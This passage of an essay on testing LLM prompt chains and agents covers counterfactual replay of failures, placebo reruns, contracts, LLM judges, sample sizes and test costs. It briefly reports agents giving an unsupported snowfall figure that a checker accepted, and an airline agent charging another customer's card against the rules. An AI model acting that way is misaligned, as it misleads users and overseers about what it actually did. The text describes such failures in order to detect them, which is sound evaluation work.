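Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and the lowest score was +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the benchmark doesn't establish which model is best. It does show that all 13 models could find corrections that worked. The placebo, which restarted at a random step with the agent's original action, succeeded 28% of the time. Without it, those recoveries would have been attributed to the diagnosis.

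In one failure that shows how the score works, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its final email was missing or incomplete.

| Models | Replacement | Successes in 5 | Placebo successes in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, including Grok 4.7 | Step 43: new email | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Step 43: new email | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 34: look up an order | 3 | 0 |
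| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Step 42: different refund amount | 0 | 3 |

The placebo did better at step 42 than at step 43, probably because restarting at step 42 let the agent write the email again. Each correction therefore needs to be compared with a placebo at the same step. Gemini's change turned a run with a good chance of recovery into one that always failed.

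A rule that always names the last step scored well on some labelled benchmarks, but it does badly here. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. By then, a single action often can't undo earlier damage. But when models chose the last step freely, their corrections succeeded 90% of the time, mostly because the agent had left out one final action.

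Five of the failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation. Some runs contained several independent mistakes, which one action can't fix. The models' average score was +13.4 on the 13 failures where the checker found at least three kinds of error, compared with +73.5 on failures where the only errors were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email.

The four Claude models' scores are probably too low. The researchers ran the models below their highest reasoning setting because, at that setting, the models could use up the 64,000-token limit before answering. With the highest setting and a higher limit, Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from +32.3 to +47.4. The researchers could not afford to rerun Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 this way, which had scored between +36.1 and +42.9.

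Models that could explain failures couldn't always prevent them. On the same runs, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower when it had to intervene live than when it had to explain the failures.

All 62 failures come from one simulated environment, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of them. The scores may be quite different for other agents or for failures that sometimes correct themselves.

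### A repair is not always the cause

In the late-delivery case, writing a new email at step 43 and looking at an order again at step 34 each fixed the run. *ReplayRCA* discusses a similar case in which an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or entering the right amount can repair the run. The first correction is closer to where the mistake began, but the benchmark accepts either because an operator mainly needs one that works.

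For the kettle, the most reliable repair would be to replace the decision "Refuse; $0" with "Refund; $40", because the reply step would then confirm the refund almost every time. But the decision step had made no mistake, and a developer who rewrote its prompt could damage a prompt that works. One safeguard is to allow only corrections that the step could have produced from its own input. The sorting step could have chosen "faulty item", because the customer mentioned water all over the worktop. The decision step had no information about a leak, so this restriction rules out changing its decision to a refund.

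Luan and colleagues compared two ways of rerunning failures. In the first, a judge picked a suspicious step and the run was replayed from there with advice about the apparent problem. This repaired 20.1% of the 536 failures in one attempt. Replaying from a random step without advice repaired 3.7%. The study did not test the choice of step and the advice separately, so either or both could explain the difference. Replaying from a random step with advice would have been a useful comparison.

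They also found a repair that didn't fix the original fault. The task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages the agents retrieved didn't contain the data. In a complete rerun, the agents answered 30% and acknowledged that the figure relied on general historical patterns. The checker accepted the answer, even though the search had failed again in the same way. A developer who saw only the score would have thought the problem was solved.

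Conversely, a step may still be at fault even if correcting it alone doesn't fix the run. If the run needs both a new label and new facts, only a replay with both corrected will show that.

### Changing one run or changing the prompt

When a developer changes the kettle's label to "faulty item" in a replay, the new label is certain to be right because the developer already knows what happened. The shop can't do this for future customers, so it has to change the sorting prompt, perhaps by adding "Treat any mention of a problem as a fault", and the new prompt will process every message.

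Suppose that, in 1,000 messages, the old prompt mislabels 50 faulty items as unwanted and correctly labels 600 unwanted ones. The new line fixes 40 of the 50, including the kettle, but it also mislabels 60 of the 600 as faulty because the customers mention a problem with the colour or size. The new prompt would then make 20 more labelling mistakes than the old one, even though the replay's result for the kettle would have been correct. The replay also doesn't show that the new line would produce the right label for the kettle, because the replay inserted that label directly.

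*Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this gap. Its system, ContextEvo, replays single decisions to help diagnose failures, then changes how the program selects and stores information for all tasks. The researchers tested it with two models on three benchmarks and held out some tasks.

After the first round of changes, scores rose by an average of 4.3 points on the tasks whose runs had guided the changes. On the tasks kept aside, scores rose in three of the six tests and fell in the other three, with an average change of about zero. The most extreme case was GPT-5.6 Luna on difficult web questions, which gained 10.5 points on the tasks that guided the changes and lost 6.1 on those kept aside. That loss is six questions out of 98, so it could be chance. A second round went better with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose scores on the tasks kept aside rose on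 two benchmarks and stayed the same on the third.

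## What an adequate evaluation requires

A replay can show what would have saved one customer's refund, but the shop also needs to know whether a new prompt helps customers in general. *Testing LLM chains*, a documentation page for the testing tool promptfoo, presents component tests and end-to-end tests as alternatives. There are good arguments for using either or both.

### Parts, outcomes or both

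Testing each step separately is quicker than testing the whole chain. A test of the decision step takes one model call instead of the four needed to run the refund chain, and if it fails, testers know which prompt needs work. Testers can also write rare cases themselves. The shop might wait months for a customer to report a fault on day 365, but a tester can write that case in a minute. Testers could skip testing the whole chain if they knew that every step did its job on every input it could receive and that the jobs fitted together, but they rarely know what those inputs are.

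People who test only outcomes can reply that customers never see the sorting step's label. Several routes may lead to the right refund, so a test of the steps can penalise a good run. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk with a written procedure. A rule that required the tools to be called in one fixed order caught all 50 uses of a wrong tool on scripted runs and raised no false alarms. On runs by a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the procedure's own checker had passed. Outcome tests can also be reused after a redesign. If the shop merges two prompts into one, it has to discard their component tests, but it can still use its old messages and the right refunds.

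An evaluation that checks only outcomes can miss a broken rule. In Mohammadi's simulation, an agent that skips the eligibility check and refunds the right amount sends the same reply as one that made the check. The customer in this case was eligible, but an agent that skips the check could also refund a customer who isn't.

In *AgenTest*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such violations stay hidden. Their tool collects business rules from an agent's prompt and tool descriptions. For each rule, it sets up a situation where the rule applies, has a model play the customer, and checks the whole run. They tested agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company, each with two models. In the paper's opening example, a customer asks the airline's agent to add a bag to someone else's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges the other person's card.

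Checking only the final state of the database would miss 60% of the runs that broke a rule with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 59% with Qwen-3.8-Flash. In 42% and 37% of the runs, respectively, the database had not changed. In the other missed runs, it ended in a state that a run following the rules could also have produced.

These figures are shares of runs with a violation, and Quan and colleagues designed most of the tests to provoke violations. When the simulated customers behaved normally, the systems broke only 6 of 504 tested rules. The systems were also single agents with tools, so the figures may not apply to a fixed chain. A tester who read the conversation as well as the database would have caught some of the hidden cases. Even so, a team that checks only the final state would miss many violations.

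The same experiment shows the limits of narrow tests. Three other testing methods found 20 broken rules with DeepSeek and 25 with Qwen that AgenTest missed, although AgenTest had tested each of those rules separately. Most of these failures arose in long tasks with several goals, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation in the same conversation.

The evidence therefore favours testing both the whole system, to decide whether a new version is good enough to use, and its individual steps, to find where it needs work. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on questions from engineers who took an evaluation course, recommends first judging whether the whole system met the user's goal, then testing individual steps in the workflows that fail most often.

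### Would a stronger model make chains unnecessary?

A strong enough model could read the customer's message, the order and the policy, and decide the refund in a single call. The shop would then have no intermediate outputs or interactions between prompts to test. This may well be the best design when the chain is as simple as the shop's. The shop can find out by running a single-prompt version on the same old messages and comparing the refunds, which is another reason to have an outcome test. It should drop the chain if the single prompt does better.

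Longer tasks still need several calls, since a model that looks something up and then acts on the result is running a chain. No model can reliably follow a rule it hasn't been given. In AgenTest, 45 of the 89 rules broken by agents using DeepSeek, and 44 of the 121 broken by agents using Qwen, appeared in neither the prompt nor the tool descriptions. Neither model is among the strongest, and a better one would probably guess that customers shouldn't change each other's bookings. But it couldn't know that a particular shop accepts returns for 30 days rather than 14.

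### A procedure for the refund chain

The shop could evaluate its chain in seven parts:

| What the shop does | Question it answers | What the shop misses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a contract for each prompt | What counts as a mistake at this step? | Faults that nobody has defined |
| Tests each step on clean inputs and on real outputs from earlier steps | Can the prompt do its job, and does it do so in use? | Prompts that work only on tidy examples |
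| Replaces intermediate outputs with correct ones | How much could better earlier steps gain? | Limits set by the later steps |
| Runs the whole chain repeatedly on fixed cases | How often do customers get the right result? | Steps that fit together badly, and results due to luck |
| Tests edits to connected steps together | Do the edits help or harm each other? | Edits that work only as a pair, or fail only as a pair |
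| Replays a sample of failures | What would have saved this run? | Plausible diagnoses that are wrong |
| Repeats the tests after any change of prompt or model | Did anything get worse? | Damage to steps that nobody edited |

**Contracts.** A prompt's contract, as Dingler describes it, sets out the task, the form of the inputs and outputs, the failures the developer will tolerate, and limits on time and cost. Because outputs vary, the contract sets rates, such as at least 95% of outputs in the required format. Ordinary programs often stop with an error when they receive something they can't handle. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models usually give no such signal and try to answer anyway. If the shop's code fetched the wrong order, the extraction step would probably return well-formatted facts about the wrong item. Code between the steps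 therefore has to check whatever parts of the contract it can, such as whether the order number matches.

AgenTest writes its rules in the Given–When–Then form that software testers use, which also suits prompts. A rule for the extraction step could be "Given a message that mentions a fault, when the step records the facts, then the condition field names the fault, whatever the label." The kettle run would have failed this test.

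The form also helps with rules that have exceptions. To test a refusal, a case has to fail every condition under which the shop gives a refund. It isn't enough to say that the item is used and 35 days old, because those facts rule out a refund only for an unwanted item, and they are also true of the kettle. AgenTest builds one case for each way a request can be approved, and others that rule out all of them.

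A model can draft contracts, but a person has to review them. PromptPex, the tool from Sharma and colleagues, derives rules from a prompt and generates tests for them. For a prompt that labels parts of speech, it assumed that the input would be a single word, which revealed that the prompt's author had not specified how to treat two-word terms such as "ice cream". However, the tool checks whether outputs comply with the prompt, not whether they are correct. If the decision prompt gave the wrong time limit, the tests would enforce it. Reviewers of AgenTest's drafts judged 88% of its 551 rules correct, and 81% of those that the model had inferred from general knowledge.

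**Clean and real inputs.** For the decision step, clean inputs are facts written by a tester, and real inputs are labels and facts that the chain produced from old messages. The gap between the step's scores on the two sets, 9 points in the earlier invented example, shows how much the chain loses because of the extraction step's output. Whenever the shop edits an earlier prompt, it has to record new real inputs, because the old ones will no longer represent what the chain produces.

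Each real input needs two right answers, one for what the policy requires given the facts the step received and one for what the customer should get. The kettle decision matched the first but not the second. A tester who checks only the customer's refund may rewrite a prompt that works, and one who checks only against the facts received won't notice that the chain has failed.

**Correct intermediate outputs.** Next, as in the captioning experiment, staff correct the outputs of the earlier steps. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

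| Corrected by staff | Right refunds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Labels | 84% |
| Labels and facts | 95% |

Better sorting alone would gain about 4 points at most with the present extraction prompt, so the shop should not spend a month on it. The decision prompt causes the last 5 points of failures, so improving the earlier steps would not remove them. These limits apply only to the current prompts, since a new decision prompt might make better or worse use of the same facts.

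End-to-end runs should use the same messages for every version of the chain. Code should check the steps the program took as well as the refund, for example that the program consulted the policy before it paid. When two edits affect the same intermediate output, the shop should test all four combinations of the old and new versions and calculate how much the effect of one edit depends on the other. Edits to separate parts of the chain are less likely to need this.

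**Replays and reruns.** An adequate evaluation puts a sample of failures through counterfactual replay, with unchanged reruns as the control, and reruns the whole suite after any change. Dingler counts a change to a prompt's examples, the retrieval code, the sampling settings or the model as a change to the prompt. AgenTest's results support including the model. One rule barred the agents from sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. With the same prompts and tools, they broke it in 69% of ordinary tests with DeepSeek and 32% with Qwen. But Qwen broke more of the other rules, 121 to DeepSeek's 89. A good result with one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, although the shop can reuse the contracts.

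### Checking the judge

In AgenTest's ordinary tests, fixed rules in code handled 85% of the checks. For the rest, such as whether a reply makes a false promise, the shop has to measure how often its LLM judge is right.

Some judges agree closely with people. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge matched human decisions 96% of the time on 50 tasks, and it disagreed with people about as often as with itself on a second run. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a judge matched human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. These lower figures could matter because *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that misclassifying even 10–15% of runs can substantially change how agents rank.

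A judge can also have high agreement with people without finding any defects. If 95% of replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic quality gate of a deployed food-ordering agent with a full human review of its conversations. The gate had caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found in one batch, and none of the 23 defects they found in another.

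The judge behind the gate detected many of the problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. But the judge could score only customer intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The software that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use these scores. This is a single company's product, but it shows that a team has to test the whole gate, including what the software does with the judge's verdicts.

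Other judges flag nearly every run, correct or not. In Mohammadi's tests, a small model that checked each step flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 correct runs. A larger model that was given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of correct ones. This judge could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged, and it flagged those runs exactly as often as the matching correct runs.

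When Mohammadi gave the larger model the full trace and told it to check every step, the model flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 replies that contained an invented promise. Since the same judge can catch every fault of one type and miss most of another, the shop should measure how well it detects each type separately.

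For each type of failure, hamel.dev recommends a separate judge and 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples, with some set aside for a final test. The shop should then report two rates: the share of good outputs that the judge passes, *s*, and the share of bad outputs that it rejects, *c*. Even with 50 bad examples, an estimate of 80% for *c* has a margin of error of about 11 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these rates to correct a judge's results. If the true success rate is θ, the judge will on average report

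*p* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)(1 − *c*), so θ = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose *s* is 95% and *c* is 80%. A chain with a true success rate of 80% then scores 80%, because the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out, but a chain with a true rate of 85% scores only 83.75%. The judge shrinks a 5-point difference to 3.75 points, making it harder to detect. The correction also fails for a gate that passes everything, because *s* is then 100% and *c* is 0%, so the formula divides by zero.

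### How many cases?

Rudd and colleagues calculate that a team needs about 246 cases to estimate a success rate near 80% to within 5 points. Comparing two versions takes more, because both estimates are uncertain. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of cases:

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)².

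The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions would appear to differ in only 5% of tests. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. The variance σ² measures how much the difference between the two scores varies from case to case.

If each version runs on its own set of cases, σ² is *p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>). To tell 80% from 85%, the shop would need an *N* of about 900 cases per version, since σ² is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875. With the imperfect judge above, it would need about 1,650.

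Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number, because a confusing message is likely to be hard for both versions and its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results, the variance falls by

2ρ√(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)).

At a correlation of 0.5, the shop needs about 455 cases. At that correlation, the new version fixes about 10% of cases, breaks about 5%, and agrees with the old version on the rest. In 40 real comparisons between models, Kotawala found that testing both models on the same cases reduced the required number of cases by a median factor of 2.15. Two versions of a chain that differ in one prompt may agree more often than two different models do, which would reduce the number further.

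An interaction is harder to measure because it combines four success rates, each with its own error. With separate cases and success rates mostly between 80% and 85%, detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 1,800 cases in each of the four cells, four times the total for comparing two versions. Using the same cases in all four cells helps here too. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* explains that an interaction in a two-by-two design can be reduced to a single difference. The shop calculates the interaction for each message and tests whether the average differs from zero.

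| What the shop wants to detect | Separate cases | Shared cases, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% against 85% | 900 per version (1,800 runs) | 455 (910 runs) |
| Interaction of 5 points | 1,800 per cell (7,200 runs) | 900 (3,600 runs) |
| Interaction of 17 points | 165 per cell (660 runs) | 85 (340 runs) |

The last row uses the invented results for the new extraction and decision prompts. Detecting an interaction that large takes relatively few cases, but halving the interaction quadruples the number needed, so small interactions quickly become impractical to detect. Medicine has the same problem. The plan for a trial of exercise during cancer treatment, *Design of a randomized controlled trial of physical training and cancer (Phys-Can)*, notes that interactions are often much smaller than main effects and that clinical trials rarely have 80% power to detect them.

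### What counts as one observation

The formulas assume that each case adds independent information, but three runs on the same message add less than three runs on different messages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which the chance of passing varies evenly across cases from 0 to 100%. Running each case twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times halves it. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which cases the tester chose. In this example, 200 cases run three times each take 600 runs but give only as much precision as 360 cases run once.

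A shop with plenty of old messages should therefore add messages before it adds repeats. Repeats are more useful when an expert has to work out the right answer for each case. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the results steadier, because the test would then measure a chain that customers don't use.

Similar test cases also add less information than the same number of varied ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a model on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each.

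A standard approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per source and ρ is now the correlation between variants. For Qiu's problems, ρ was about 0.74. If the shop asked a model to write 10 variants of each of 20 messages, and the variants were as alike as those problems, its 200 cases would be worth about 26 unrelated ones. Groups of real tasks can be much more varied. For software repairs from the same code repository, ρ was typically about 0.04, so 200 cases in groups of ten would be worth about 150 unrelated ones.

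*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable for test sets with fewer than a few hundred cases.

Agents that talk to each other are not independent observations. If one of nine agents makes a mistake and the others read it, all nine may give the same wrong answer, and recording nine failures would count one mistake nine times. Thirty runs of a nine-agent team therefore provide 30 observations of the team, not 270.

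*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether conversation also changes agents in ways unrelated to its topic. Eight copies of a model discussed a budget over 30 rounds, and each answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies given the same instructions but no discussion. The result held for two different budgets.

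Conversation may not be the main reason for the shift, because copies that wrote privately for a similar number of calls changed about three-quarters as much, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The argument for counting runs still holds, because the agents in a run share a history however much their questionnaire answers drift.

### What the tests cost

Testing all 16 combinations of old and new prompts, with 200 cases, 3 repeats and 4 calls per run, takes

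16 × 200 × 3 × 4 = 38,400 calls.

A judge that reads every reply adds another 9,600 calls. At an assumed one cent per call, the total is $480, which is affordable once but less so if the evaluation is rerun after every edit.

A half-fraction design tests 8 of the 16 combinations, for example those with an even number of new prompts, and takes 19,200 calls. In these eight combinations, the sorting and extraction prompts are the same age (both old or both new) exactly when the decision and reply prompts are. If the chain does better when the ages match, the shop can't tell which pair is responsible. For the same reason, it can't separate the sorting-decision interaction from the extraction-reply interaction, or the sorting-reply interaction from the extraction-decision interaction.

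Knowing how the steps connect can sometimes show which interaction is more likely. The decision step uses the extracted facts, while the reply step never receives the label from the sorting step, so an interaction between extraction and decision is more likely than one between sorting and reply. But the extraction step uses the label and the reply step uses the decision, so the layout can't show whether the interaction is between sorting and extraction or between decision and reply.

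For this chain, the shop has a better option. If the score is whether the refund is right, the reply prompt can't affect it, because the amount is already fixed when the reply step runs. The shop can leave that prompt out and test all 8 combinations of the other three:

8 × 200 × 3 × 3 = 14,400 calls.

This is cheaper than the half-fraction and doesn't confuse any interactions. The shop can test the reply prompts separately on recorded decisions.

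The shop can save more calls by storing intermediate outputs. Each sorting prompt begins four of the 8 combinations, which can share its output for each message and repeat. Each message and repeat then takes 2 sorting calls, 4 extraction calls and 8 decision calls, or 14 instead of 24, and the total falls to 8,400. But one unlucky label now affects four combinations, so the shop learns less about the sorting prompts from the same number of runs.

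Testing more combinations also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. If all seven new combinations performed the same as the old chain and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one appeared to differ at the 5% significance level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can apply a standard correction across all the comparisons. The correction reduces false positives but also makes real differences harder to detect, so a shop with few cases should test fewer combinations.

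### What to keep on a small budget

The cheapest useful measures need few or no model calls. The shop should save the full trace of every run, because it can't add missing inputs later. It should also use code to check the format and required fields between steps. hamel.dev suggests having one person who knows the users well spend half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. This advice comes from experience and is not a tested minimum.

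After that, the shop should collect about 100 unrelated old messages with known correct refunds and run each new version on all of them once, which takes 400 calls. If the versions' results on these shared messages have a correlation of 0.5, the shop can reliably detect a difference of about 11 points, which is enough to notice a broken prompt but not to choose between two good ones.

When runs fail, a reviewer can record the last step that worked and the first that went wrong, then count how often each pair occurs. In an example on hamel.dev, 12 failures occurred between writing a database query and running it, and only 2 between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry. The team can then write component tests for the point where most failures occur instead of for every step.

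It should still test two edits together when one prompt takes the other's output as input. Running the four combinations of old and edited prompts on the same 100 messages takes 1,600 calls, which is enough to detect an interaction as large as the 17 points in the invented example. It can leave the full grid of combinations for later. It can also postpone using a judge for the tone of the replies, because labelling 100 examples to check the judge would take longer than reading the week's failures.
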